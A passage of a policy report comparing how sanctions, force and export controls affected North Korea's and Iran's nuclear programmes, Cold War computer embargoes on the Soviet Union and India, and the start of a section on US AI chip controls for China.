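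Fear of overthrow still looks like a real motive, because North Korea acted on it in private negotiations as well as in speeches. It asked for security promises in 1994, 2002 and 2005, when it could have asked only for money. It has also had reason to doubt its allies, since the Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990 and China did so in 1992. That left the North much like Taiwan after Nixon's visit to Beijing. This may be why Kim does not feel he can manage with fewer weapons, despite the treaty with Russia.

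Iran supports his reasoning only in part. Bennett (2026) notes in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* that the United States struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war and that Iran's system of government survived. It did so without a bomb, but many of its top leaders were killed. For a ruler who worries mainly about his own life, those deaths are a strong argument for having a bomb.

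### Why this programme got through

In *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, a 38 North article, Park and Kidron (2026) attribute the different outcomes to the two countries' neighbours. Israel was willing to attack nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran and bear the consequences. South Korea would not risk a war, and none of its three presidents in the years before the North's first test considered one.

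Their main evidence is the crisis of June 1994. When South Korean President Kim Young-sam learned that the United States was planning to bomb Yongbyon, he summoned the American ambassador and pleaded with him to stop it. He told President Clinton that a war would kill countless people and wreck the economy. Fourteen years later, according to a leaked American cable, he privately regretted objecting.

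This is a better explanation of why North Korea had time to build a bomb than of the other cases. Israel's strike on Osirak set off a secret weapons programme in Iraq that ended only with the American-led war of 1991. Park and Kidron themselves leave open whether Israel has stopped Iran or only delayed it. Kim Young-sam was also one of several obstacles in 1994. Former President Carter went to Pyongyang that month and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze its nuclear programme, and American commanders expected enormous casualties if war broke out.

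South Korea and Israel also faced very different risks. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border and within range of North Korean artillery, while Israel is hundreds of kilometres from Iran. North Korea could therefore deter an attack with conventional weapons while it worked on nuclear ones. It also had a defence treaty with China, which had fought for it in the 1950s. Park and Kidron accept that geography, memories of the Korean War and the hope of reunification matter, but argue that leaders still had a choice. Leaders did have a choice, but South Korea stood to suffer far more from a war than Israel did.

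*The North Korean Way of Proliferation*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, offers another explanation: North Korea kept moving towards a usable weapon, while Iran stopped just short of one. Iran hoped that being close to a bomb would give it protection and bargaining power without the penalties for having one. The two explanations are complementary, because South Korea's fear of war made an attack on the North unlikely for several years, and the North used that time to get past the point where an attack would be reasonable.

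Sanctions play little part in either account. They can slow a programme or leave it poorer, but North Korea had the two things its programme mainly needed, time and safety from attack.

### An arsenal that is no longer for sale

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that North Korea had about 60 warheads in January 2026 and enough material for at least 30 more (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). Its estimate had risen by ten in a year and by 30 since 2023 (The Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026). In August, Trump put the number at 57, while South Korea's defence minister put it at 80 to 120 (AFP, *Trump says will meet North Korea's Kim Jong Un later this year*, 2026). Some of these figures may include material not yet made into warheads.

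North Korea's production of bomb material has sped up since the first Trump term. Outlook India reports that it now makes enough for 12 to 15 bombs a year, about double the earlier figure, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, says 10 to 20. Russia was helping North Korea evade sanctions during this growth, but the new plants must have taken years to plan and build, so Russian help cannot explain all of it.

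Trump spent much of 2026 trying to arrange another meeting with Kim. In August he scaled back military exercises with South Korea, as the North had long demanded, and he hoped to see Kim during a summit in China in November. Kim did not publicly respond. AP (2026) reports that days after the summit Kim toured two factories that make nuclear material, passing rows of what looked like centrifuges, and called North Korea's nuclear status "an irreversible reality". He has said that he would talk if Washington dropped its "hostile policy" and accepted that status.

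Trump may have little to offer that Kim wants. Sanctions relief was very valuable to Kim in 2019, when North Korea's exports had just collapsed, but Russia now provides some of the same benefits. China used to call for denuclearisation but has stopped mentioning it, and Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026. Under the decision rule described earlier, the programme has already succeeded and North Korea has already made most of the sacrifices it required, so sanctions would make Kim give up the bomb only if they harmed him more than losing it would.

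Kim may also expect Washington to give way. Thae Yong Ho, a senior North Korean diplomat who defected in 2016, told The Economist that Kim assured his officials that the United States would eventually accept their bomb, as it had accepted Pakistan's. This is one man's account, but it suggests that Kim took encouragement from Pakistan as well as warnings from Iraq and Libya.

Some of Kim's opponents are now lowering their aims. Lee proposes to start with a freeze and leave disarmament for later. Victor Cha, who negotiated with North Korea under George W. Bush, wants a "cold peace" based partly on arms control. Either would be easier for Kim to accept than disarmament, but other governments could conclude that a state can break the NPT and have its arsenal accepted if it holds out long enough. A freeze would also need to be verified, and North Korea has not let in international nuclear inspectors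 since 2009.

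## Iran: sanctions, a deal, and two wars

Unlike North Korea, Iran stopped short of building a nuclear weapon. By June 2025 it could have enriched uranium to weapons grade within two weeks of deciding to, but American intelligence agencies judged that it had halted its weapons programme in 2003 and never restarted it. Between 2003 and 2025, Iran faced heavy sanctions, accepted limits on its nuclear work in a 2015 agreement, and abandoned those limits after the United States withdrew in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants in June 2025 and began a much larger war against it on 28 February 2026.

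### An option on a bomb

Many countries have some nuclear latency just because they have a nuclear industry. Iran built its latency on purpose, so that it could choose to make a bomb later. Brewer (2026) calls this strategy hedging in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*

Iran's leaders came close to admitting this. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026), a study for an Israeli think tank, quotes a 2015 interview with Rafsanjani, a former president. Rafsanjani said Iran had restarted its programme during the war with Iraq to have an option in case its enemies used nuclear weapons, but had no plan to go further. Ali Khamenei, supreme leader from 1989 to 2026, saw the capability as insurance for the regime. He thought the West was using the nuclear dispute as a pretext to overthrow him, and compared the concessions Gaddafi had received to "a lollipop for children".

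The UN's inspectors believe that Iran had a coordinated secret weapons programme and gave it up in 2003, according to Watson's *Wie nah ist der Iran an der Bombe?*, a Swiss news article. Iran denies that it ever had one. Brewer, a former US intelligence official, attributes the halt to international pressure and the risk of attack. The United States invaded Iraq that year, which made an attack on Iran plausible. Iran then concentrated on enrichment. Outside pressure had therefore led Iran to stop working on a weapon, but not to stop pursuing the ability to build one.

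John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, rejects this account. In an interview carried by Último Segundo, a Brazilian news site, he says that the weapons programme never stopped and that inspectors never got into the military bases where the work is done. But Israeli intelligence, which had penetrated the programme deeply and had strong reason to look for a bomb, also judged in 2025 that Khamenei had not ordered one. In *The future of Iran's nuclear activities*, Taha and Tawfik (2026) likewise question the common assumption that Iran wants a bomb, and stress its pursuit of latency.

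### More sanctions, more centrifuges

The United Nations first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006. The heaviest pressure began in December 2011, when an American law threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil. The European Union then stopped buying the oil in July 2012. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half in two years, while the number of centrifuges it had more than doubled. The figures below are approximate, and those for oil after 2018 are estimates because Iran hid many of its sales.

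| Year | Oil exports (barrels a day) | Installed centrifuges | Highest enrichment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.5 million | 8,000 | 20% |
| 2013 | 1.1 million | 19,000 | 20% |
| 2017, under the agreement | over 2 million | 6,000 | 3.67% |
| Late 2020 | 0.5 million | over 6,000 | 4.5% |
| Mid-2025 | 1.5 million | 20,000 | 60% |

In 2013, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani as president after he promised to improve the economy by ending the nuclear dispute. In secret talks in Oman that year, the Obama administration also let Iran know that it could accept some enrichment, after years of US demands that Iran stop enriching altogether. The talks led to an interim deal that November and to the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015.

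Sommerfeld (2026), writing for a German military institute, describes the deal as a set of conditions for Iran in return for the gradual lifting of UN, American and European sanctions. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to under 300 kg. Iran would then have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors could also monitor the production of centrifuges and their parts, which made it much harder to equip a secret plant.

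Sanctions alone had secured none of this. They gave Iran a reason to bargain, since a country still selling its oil freely would have gained little from relief. But Iran could get that relief only because the United States was willing to accept limits on enrichment rather than a complete end to it, which Iran had refused for years. Neither the sanctions nor the American concession would probably have been enough alone.

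The agreement slowed Iran down without ending its hedging, and many of the limits would eventually have expired. Opponents in Washington complained about this and about the rules for inspecting military sites. The deal contained no American promise to leave the Iranian government in power, so it did little to ease the fear Khamenei said he had.

### Pressure after the agreement

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. He restored the American sanctions and added more, in a policy he called "maximum pressure". Iran's oil exports fell below their 2013 level. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then began to break them. It enriched to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. Its stock of enriched uranium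 grew to over 2,400 kg by late 2020 and to almost 9,900 kg by June 2025.

Critics of the 2015 agreement argued that more pressure would have produced a better one. The years after 2018 are the closest thing to a test of that claim, and no better agreement followed. Supporters of maximum pressure can reply that it was never kept up for long enough, because China bought more Iranian oil from about 2021 and President Biden did less to stop those purchases. But Iran had already started to expand its programme in 2019 and 2020, when its exports were at their lowest.

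The withdrawal also created an assurance dilemma. Iran had kept its side of the deal and still lost sanctions relief, so a new promise of relief was worth less. Outsiders also knew much less about the programme afterwards. The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters explainer from October 2026, reports that inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuges after the agreement collapsed, and that nobody outside Iran now knows how many there are or where they are.

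### A deterrent that invited attack

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iran was in a regional conflict with two nuclear-armed opponents. It relied on allied armed groups such as Hezbollah, missiles and drones, and its ability to build a bomb. Brewer finds that the nuclear threat had some effect at first. The United States persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because officials feared that Iran would respond by expanding its programme.

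In 2024 Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build a bomb if Israel attacked. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that after a strike on the nuclear sites "our deterrence will change", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Israel then crippled Hezbollah, and that October it bombed Iran's air defences and missile factories. Israel spared the main nuclear sites more because of American objections than because of Kharrazi's threat, since it struck them the following year, when a different American president did not object.

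As its other defences failed, Iran moved closer to a bomb. Its scientists quietly worked on computer modelling, explosives and metallurgy useful for a weapon. American intelligence agencies noticed, and by July 2024 they had dropped their statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. In early 2025 Iran was reportedly looking into a crude bomb it could build quickly. American officials still did not think Khamenei had decided to build one, but this work was a major reason for the Israeli attack in June.

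Fuhrmann argues that latency deters only when a state can make bomb material, has a great deal at stake, and is not plainly committed to building a weapon. Brewer argues that Iran met all three conditions and still failed to deter attack. Tristan Volpe's theory explains the failure better. He argues that a state very close to a bomb can easily threaten to build one but struggles to convince others that it will hold back if they leave it alone. Iran's programme was advanced enough to frighten Israel but vulnerable to bombing. At a similar stage, North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul to deter an attack.

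A single case can't show that latency never deters. Israel accepted far more risk after October 2023 than before, and it had unusually good intelligence on Iran. A hedging state with stronger conventional forces and better-kept secrets might be better able to deter an attack.

### What the strikes destroyed

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign by bombing the deeply buried sites. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme but was seriously concerned about Iran's uranium enrichment.

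The strikes destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and badly damaged the underground plants there and at Fordow. They also killed nuclear scientists and much of the military leadership. What happened to the uranium is much less clear. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing started, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a small plant could do the rest.

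Iran soon began to rebuild. Zimmt describes faster construction at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, and efforts to restore enrichment at Fordow. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 agreement to bring back the UN sanctions.

The war that began in February 2026 went far beyond the nuclear programme. Brewer describes its aims as toppling the government and destroying Iran's conventional forces. An Israeli air strike killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones across the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June, but fighting resumed about two weeks later, and the United States has since blockaded Iran's ports.

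The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that a little over 200 kg of Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium was probably still in tunnels at Isfahan, with some more at Natanz. By the agency's measure, the Isfahan material alone would be enough for four or five bombs. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites a higher estimate of 265 to 287 kg at Isfahan and perhaps 80 kg at Fordow, from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. Most of the uranium is stored in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank, which would be easy to move if Iran can reach them. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe it can, through a narrow opening.

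Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and in November 2026 it said this would continue until the war ended permanently and its conditions were met. Gulf News' *Iran raises prospect of 90% uranium enrichment* reports that the agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the first attack. There is no verified evidence that Iran has used the time without inspections to move towards a bomb, and even Israel does not claim that Iran is enriching uranium at present.

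### The terms under discussion

By late November 2026, talks had stalled, although the two governments were still exchanging messages through Qatar and Pakistan. The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. In October, Vice President Vance asked only for a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity, without defining the term.

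Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a state newspaper that the country's enriched uranium would not leave Iran, though he thought "a fair solution" was possible (The Times of Israel, *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium*, 2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian had earlier offered to dilute it and allow inspections as part of a comprehensive agreement. Dilution would make the uranium much less useful for a bomb, but Iran could enrich it again if it had enough working centrifuges. Russia has offered to take the uranium instead, which would be harder to reverse.

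Araghchi also wants assurances against another war. He asked what use an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later, and noted how soon fighting had resumed after the June memorandum. Iran's other conditions include an end to the blockade and the lifting of sanctions. On 1 December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested a compromise that would allow Iran limited enrichment in exchange for free passage through Hormuz. BOL News' *UN chief says US attack on Iran was a miscalculation* also reports that Trump says he is no longer seeking a deal, because he wants a lasting end to the conflict rather than a temporary arrangement. Trump added that he was not trying to change Iran's leadership but would welcome a change, which is unlikely to reassure a government that fears being overthrown.

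In 2015 Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium in exchange for sanctions relief. It now wants protection from attack as well, while the United States is asking for more than the 2015 agreement required. The military campaigns have reduced what Iran can do, but they have not yet produced an agreement broader than the one Trump abandoned.

### Whether force has raised the demand for a bomb

Azadeh Zamirirad's *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, published by the German foreign policy institute SWP in October 2026, describes a shift in Iran's nuclear doctrine from "calculated latency" to "calculated ambiguity". Latency depends on opponents knowing roughly what a state can do. Under ambiguity, they would have to guess, and might hold back for fear that the state had already gone further than they thought.

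Open support for a bomb has grown among Iranian politicians. Zimmt records that 71 members of parliament called for nuclear weapons in September 2025. The following month Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said that Iran should have developed a bomb in the 1990s. After the second war, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament, argued that Iran had already suffered the consequences of building a bomb and might as well build one. Libnanews' *Iran* reports that a Friday prayer leader in Tehran called for a change of doctrine in October 2026, but that the head of Iran's security council denied any formal decision to change it.

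Calls like these are weak evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb. Members of parliament do not control the nuclear programme, and officials may want to frighten Washington into a better offer. The change of leader matters more. Ali Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons and preferred to stop just short of building one, but his son and successor has not repeated the ruling. Tim Bosch, a former Dutch intelligence official quoted by Último Segundo, sees no conclusive proof of a new doctrine but says that opponents of a bomb are now much weaker.

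Some Iranians still argue against building a bomb. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior Revolutionary Guard adviser, listed ten cases in which enemies had attacked nuclear-armed states. Zimmt replies that a bomb might still prevent attacks that threaten a government's survival. Other Iranian commentators point out that a few untested warheads would not deter much, and that Iran has no way to strike back after losing them. Since the second war, several officials have argued that Iran already has a better deterrent. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guard, said that control of Hormuz was worth more than "dozens of atomic bombs". Zimmt acknowledges that some of these statements could be cover for secret weapons work, but the argument about Hormuz is plausible because closing the strait hurt Iran's enemies and much of the world economy.

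The argument for using force is that Iran still has no bomb. Its three known enrichment plants are out of action, several of its weapons scientists are dead, and its leaders have learned how much foreign intelligence services know. Brewer thinks the ability to detect and disrupt secret work made Iran's leaders doubt they could finish a weapon before an attack. Zimmt reports that Abdolrasool Divsallar, a UN disarmament researcher, made a similar argument after the first campaign. Divsallar thought Iran was unlikely to change its doctrine because it lacked the allies, intelligence and conventional forces to protect itself while it built a bomb.

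This is good evidence that force denied Iran capacity, but it cannot show that the strikes stopped Iran from building a bomb, because Iran had not built one before them either. Khamenei had kept Iran just short of a bomb for years, probably because he feared an attack. That fear deterred him only while he believed that he would be spared if he held back. Israel and the United States attacked anyway, which gave his successor less reason to believe that restraint would protect him.

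The earlier decision rule helps to separate the two claims, if an attack counts among the penalties. Suppose that before the strikes a bomb was worth 100 to Iran, with an even chance of success and 45 in costs and expected penalties. Building it would have yielded a net gain of 5. Staying at the threshold was worth 50, with a 90 per cent chance of success and costs of 25, so it yielded a net gain of 20 and Iran stayed there. Suppose the strikes then halved the value of the threshold to 25, because it had failed to prevent an attack, and raised the value of a bomb to 150. Staying at the threshold would now yield a net loss, while building a bomb would yield a net gain if the chance of success were above 0.3.

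On these figures, the critics are right that force raised Iran's demand for a bomb. Supporters of force can still be right that Iran won't build one, if bombing and intelligence keep its chance of success low enough. Israel and the United States would have to keep up both for as long as the demand lasted. They have already fought two campaigns within nine months, and the second led Iran to close Hormuz. Ellie Geranmayeh, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, says Iran's nuclear capability "is largely still there".

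Ambiguity is dangerous for Iran too. The Iranian newspaper Shargh warned after the first campaign that Iran could repeat Saddam Hussein's mistake of leaving inspectors unsure. Iran may have decided against a bomb, but it has no good way to prove that while it keeps inspectors out.

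## Cold War controls on computers: the Soviet Union and India

Nuclear suppliers controlled a fairly short list of goods, many of which had few non-nuclear uses. During the Cold War, Western governments also tried to deny their rivals computers, which banks, weather services and weapons laboratories all needed. They worked mainly through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which ran from 1949 to 1994. The Soviet Union fell years behind in computing but remained a military superpower. The United States separately restricted computer exports to India, which responded by building its own supercomputers.

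### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, which brought the total to seventeen. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) explains that CoCom never became a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, including computers, telecommunications systems and machine tools. All members had to agree on each decision, and each government then enforced the lists itself.

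A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception, arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach a military user. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably made Soviet missiles more accurate. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too.

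The allies quarrelled because they feared different things and had different amounts of trade to lose. Many European governments thought trade would improve relations with Moscow, and some of their firms relied on Soviet orders. The United States wanted longer lists of controlled goods and also used controls to punish Soviet conduct, which its partners had not agreed to. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Tighter controls after the invasion of Afghanistan also did not make the Soviet army withdraw.

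In the worst scandal, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment in the early 1980s, despite a CoCom ban. A Leningrad shipyard used it to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the Japanese export paperwork described the equipment as an older, permitted model, and the Norwegian paperwork described it as civilian spare parts. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar machines. The United States uncovered the sale in 1987 and sanctioned the suppliers. Galeev and Sastry say no other evasion drew such a strong American response, which they attribute partly to anxiety about Japanese competition.

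### Soviet computers

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main family of computers on IBM's System/360. Soviet institutes had built some good machines, but these were mostly incompatible with one another and had little software. Copies of the System/360 could run programs already written for IBM's computers. Sergei Lebedev, the country's leading computer designer, opposed the plan. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, and by the time the Soviet versions went into production in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the next generation. Lind and Mastanduno cite the historian Chris Miller, who argues that copying chips had the same drawback, because whenever Soviet engineers finished reproducing a Western production plant, the technology had moved on.

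Soviet spies supplied many of the originals. The KGB set up a directorate for acquiring Western technology in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were doing this work. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence operations had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had. Firms based in the United States and West Germany also willingly helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory.

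The Soviet Union was still about ten years behind the United States in the largest computers, judging by the speeds given in *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the US government. The Elbrus-2, the fastest Soviet machine in series production, appeared in the mid-1980s and could reach 94 megaflops (million calculations per second) with ten processors. The American Cray-1 of 1976 had a theoretical peak of 160 megaflops with one processor.

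Estimates of the American lead in electronics in general are hard to reconcile. In 1978 the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls put it at two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls at the time, so it had an interest in showing that smuggling and theft had done serious damage.

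Lind and Mastanduno blame the lag mainly on the planned economy. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new technology put the quota at risk. Even the chemical industry, which could legally import whole plants, remained dependent on foreign suppliers. At one plant, managers insisted that British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. The state also used smuggled computers badly. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer.

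The controls probably also contributed. Philip Hanson, who wrote what Lind and Mastanduno call an authoritative study of Soviet technology imports, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. The embargo worked best on the largest computers. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart know of few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained a Western supercomputer and used it. Manufacturers made few of these machines and knew their customers, whereas a smuggler could hide hundreds of chips in a suitcase.

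Some of the isolation was Moscow's own choice. *High-Performance Computing*, a paper by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists, records that the Soviet government forbade its designers to use Western components. It also reports that Soviet chip makers never managed reliable large-scale production of chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western factories were making chips with over a million. The planned economy was probably the larger cause of the lag, since it held back industries that the embargo barely touched. But it also made the embargo more damaging, just as bad management made export controls more damaging to some nuclear programmes.

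Soviet weapons designers managed with weak computers. According to that paper, whose Russian authors included one who worked at the Arzamas-16 nuclear weapons laboratory, better mathematical methods had compensated very successfully for this weakness in high-priority work. In the mid-1990s an American company wanted to sell supercomputers to Arzamas-16 and another Russian weapons laboratory. An opinion article in The New York Times objected that the machines were faster than anything in Russia, which means the Soviet Union had built its whole nuclear arsenal without computers of that speed. The Russian atomic energy minister admitted that he wanted such a machine to "confirm the reliability" of existing weapons, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*.

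### The argument over whether CoCom worked

Lind and Mastanduno draw discouraging lessons for today's American controls on technology for China. They expect the control lists to keep growing, as CoCom's did. In the 1980s the Pentagon wanted to keep restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists are harder to enforce and cost allied companies more business. Lind and Mastanduno also argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of what it wanted but could not use it well, while Chinese firms are good at absorbing foreign technology. CoCom's members quarrelled even though they faced a common enemy with which they traded little. Today's allies disagree about how dangerous China is, and China is the largest trading partner of several of them.

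Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart call the controls on high-performance computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations". The departments that ran the controls were among the sponsors of Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, who nevertheless told them that the policy was becoming less effective.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. If CoCom was meant to stop the Soviet Union from matching the West militarily, it failed. If it was meant to preserve a Western lead in technology, the lead lasted, though the controls were only one cause. The controls did mostly keep the most powerful computers out of Soviet hands. Galeev and Sastry do not define "worked". They describe much the same smuggling and lax enforcement as Lind and Mastanduno, and they too have modest expectations of the current controls.

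Lind and Mastanduno's strongest point is that if the Soviet Union lagged mostly because central planning made it bad at absorbing technology, its lag is poor evidence that controls would hold back a country whose firms compete in world markets. They also say that banned technology reaches China anyway, and that shortages created by the controls are pushing Chinese firms to innovate. Both claims could be partly true, but they are in tension because shortages shrink as more technology gets through.

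They also underestimate what an imperfect embargo can do. The Soviet Union had to spend money and years obtaining things that Western firms could simply order. The West lost money too, and *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that export controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year.

### India builds its own

The United States restricted supercomputer sales to India because of its 1974 nuclear test and its work on missiles. Japan, the other main manufacturer, agreed in 1984 to coordinate its exports of the most powerful machines with the United States.

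India wanted a two-processor Cray X-MP/24, officially for monsoon and farming research. In October 1987 the United States refused but agreed to sell the single-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). The next month an Indian minister told parliament that the smaller model used the same processors and met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). The machine went to the weather service, where it stayed under American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*.

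A second sale collapsed in December 1992, when India gave up waiting for American approval. Cray had built a $10 million X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials spent two years arguing over how to keep it from military users. The journalist Stuart Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, found the computer still at the factory in Wisconsin, where Cray was using it to test spare parts.

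By then India had its own supercomputer. Patnaik writes in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* that the government decided in 1987 to develop one, largely because of delays in getting the first Cray but also because it believed Indian scientists could do it. In August 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), with about $12 million for three years. C-DAC linked many cheap processors and divided each problem among them. This method, known as parallel processing, avoided the difficult job of designing a very fast processor. The first full machine, the PARAM 8000, was ready in August 1991 and contained 256 transputers, British chips designed to work together.

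| Machine | Date | Theoretical peak (megaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP/14, sold to India | agreed 1987 | just over 200 |
| Cray X-MP/24, refused | 1987 | just over 400 |
| PARAM 8000, 256 processors | 1991 | about 1,000 |
| PARAM 8600, 64 processors | 1992 | 1,500 |

The PARAM 8000's theoretical peak speed was more than twice that of the Cray that India had been unable to buy. But Patnaik, who worked at the Indian Institute of Science, reports that it sustained only 100 to 200 megaflops on real programs, because dividing up the work takes time. That was no more than the smaller Cray's peak. A Cray also fell short of its peak in practice, so the two were probably comparable on work that suited parallel processing, and the Cray was better for much of the rest. Patnaik's figures rule out a popular story, repeated by the news site The Better India, that the PARAM 8000 reached 5 gigaflops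 and was the second-fastest supercomputer in the world.

Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore. This seems to compare theoretical peaks. If 64 processors gave 1.5 gigaflops, 256 would give 6 gigaflops, which is 28 times the 214 megaflops that is roughly the peak of one X-MP processor. If the newer PARAM also sustained only 10 to 20 per cent of its peak, it was really about three to six times as powerful. That was still a considerable achievement, but the X-MP design was eleven years old by then, and Auerbach adds that the best Crays were far more powerful than any PARAM.

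### Whether the refusal created a rival

Cray's head of international trade affairs, Lisa Kjaer, told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. Cray had just lost a sale to India and wanted looser rules. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, thought India's need to build its own machine, the PARAM, vindicated the policy. He compared the PARAM to a home-made pistol and argued that India's having one was no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

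Patnaik's account supports Kjaer on the motive, since American delays helped persuade India to start building its own supercomputer. In the earlier decision rule, the delays raised the value India placed on having one. But they were not the only cause. Indian engineers had built a small parallel computer in 1986, before the refusal of the X-MP/24, and C-DAC was at work before the dispute over the Bangalore machine. Cheap microprocessors were also making parallel computers attractive everywhere, including in the United States.

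The PARAM never competed much abroad. Martin and Raghuram wrote in 1996 that C-DAC had sold 30 of the machines in five years, only four of them to foreign buyers. A PARAM cost about $350,000, though probably for one of the smaller versions, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. C-DAC aimed to reach a teraflops, or a thousand gigaflops, by 1998. The American ASCI Red passed that mark in 1996–97 (*Linux and High-Performance Computing* (2026)). India's PARAM Padma, which had a peak of one teraflops (*Submitting Jobs on Grid*), did not arrive until the early 2000s.

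India also remained dependent on foreign chips. C-DAC spent more than 300 person-years on the first PARAMs and wrote over a million lines of software, but it imported the processors, first transputers from Britain and then chips from the American company Intel. The United States had refused to sell India a finished computer, but anyone could buy the parts for a slower one. By the early 1990s manufacturers had made more than a million transputers, and nobody could have kept them out of India. Controls that cover the chips themselves, as the present American rules for China do, make a country's task much harder than C-DAC's was.

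The more lasting result was political. *Computational Astrophysics, Data Science & AI/ML in Astronomy* (2025), a paper by Indian astronomers, still traces India's home-built supercomputers to the Cray refusal. Since that refusal, the government has put 45 billion rupees (4,500 crore) into a National Supercomputing Mission.

The restrictions did not stop India's nuclear or missile programmes. India had tested its first nuclear device two years before the Cray-1 existed, and it tested again in 1998. The safeguards on the weather service's Cray did have some effect. In 1992 an Indian newspaper reported that scientists working on a combat aircraft and missiles had tried and failed to get access to the machine. But India could use its own computers without American supervision, and its main atomic research centre and a defence laboratory built parallel machines in the same years as C-DAC did.

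In 1995 Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart concluded in *Building on the Basics* that most military uses of high-performance computing were already possible on machines too common to control, or would be by 2000. They recommended reviewing the limits every year and restricting only computers more powerful than those anyone could easily buy. Their study supplied much of the basis for the major changes to the controls that President Clinton announced that October.

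## US controls on AI chips for China: what they have restricted

In 1995 the United States relaxed its controls on computers, largely because ordinary processors had become too common to control. The chips that train advanced AI models are much scarcer. The US has restricted their sale to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules almost every year, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. China has a small share of the world's AI computing power, yet in 2026 its best models are only about six months behind the best American ones.

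### Why governments can control AI chips

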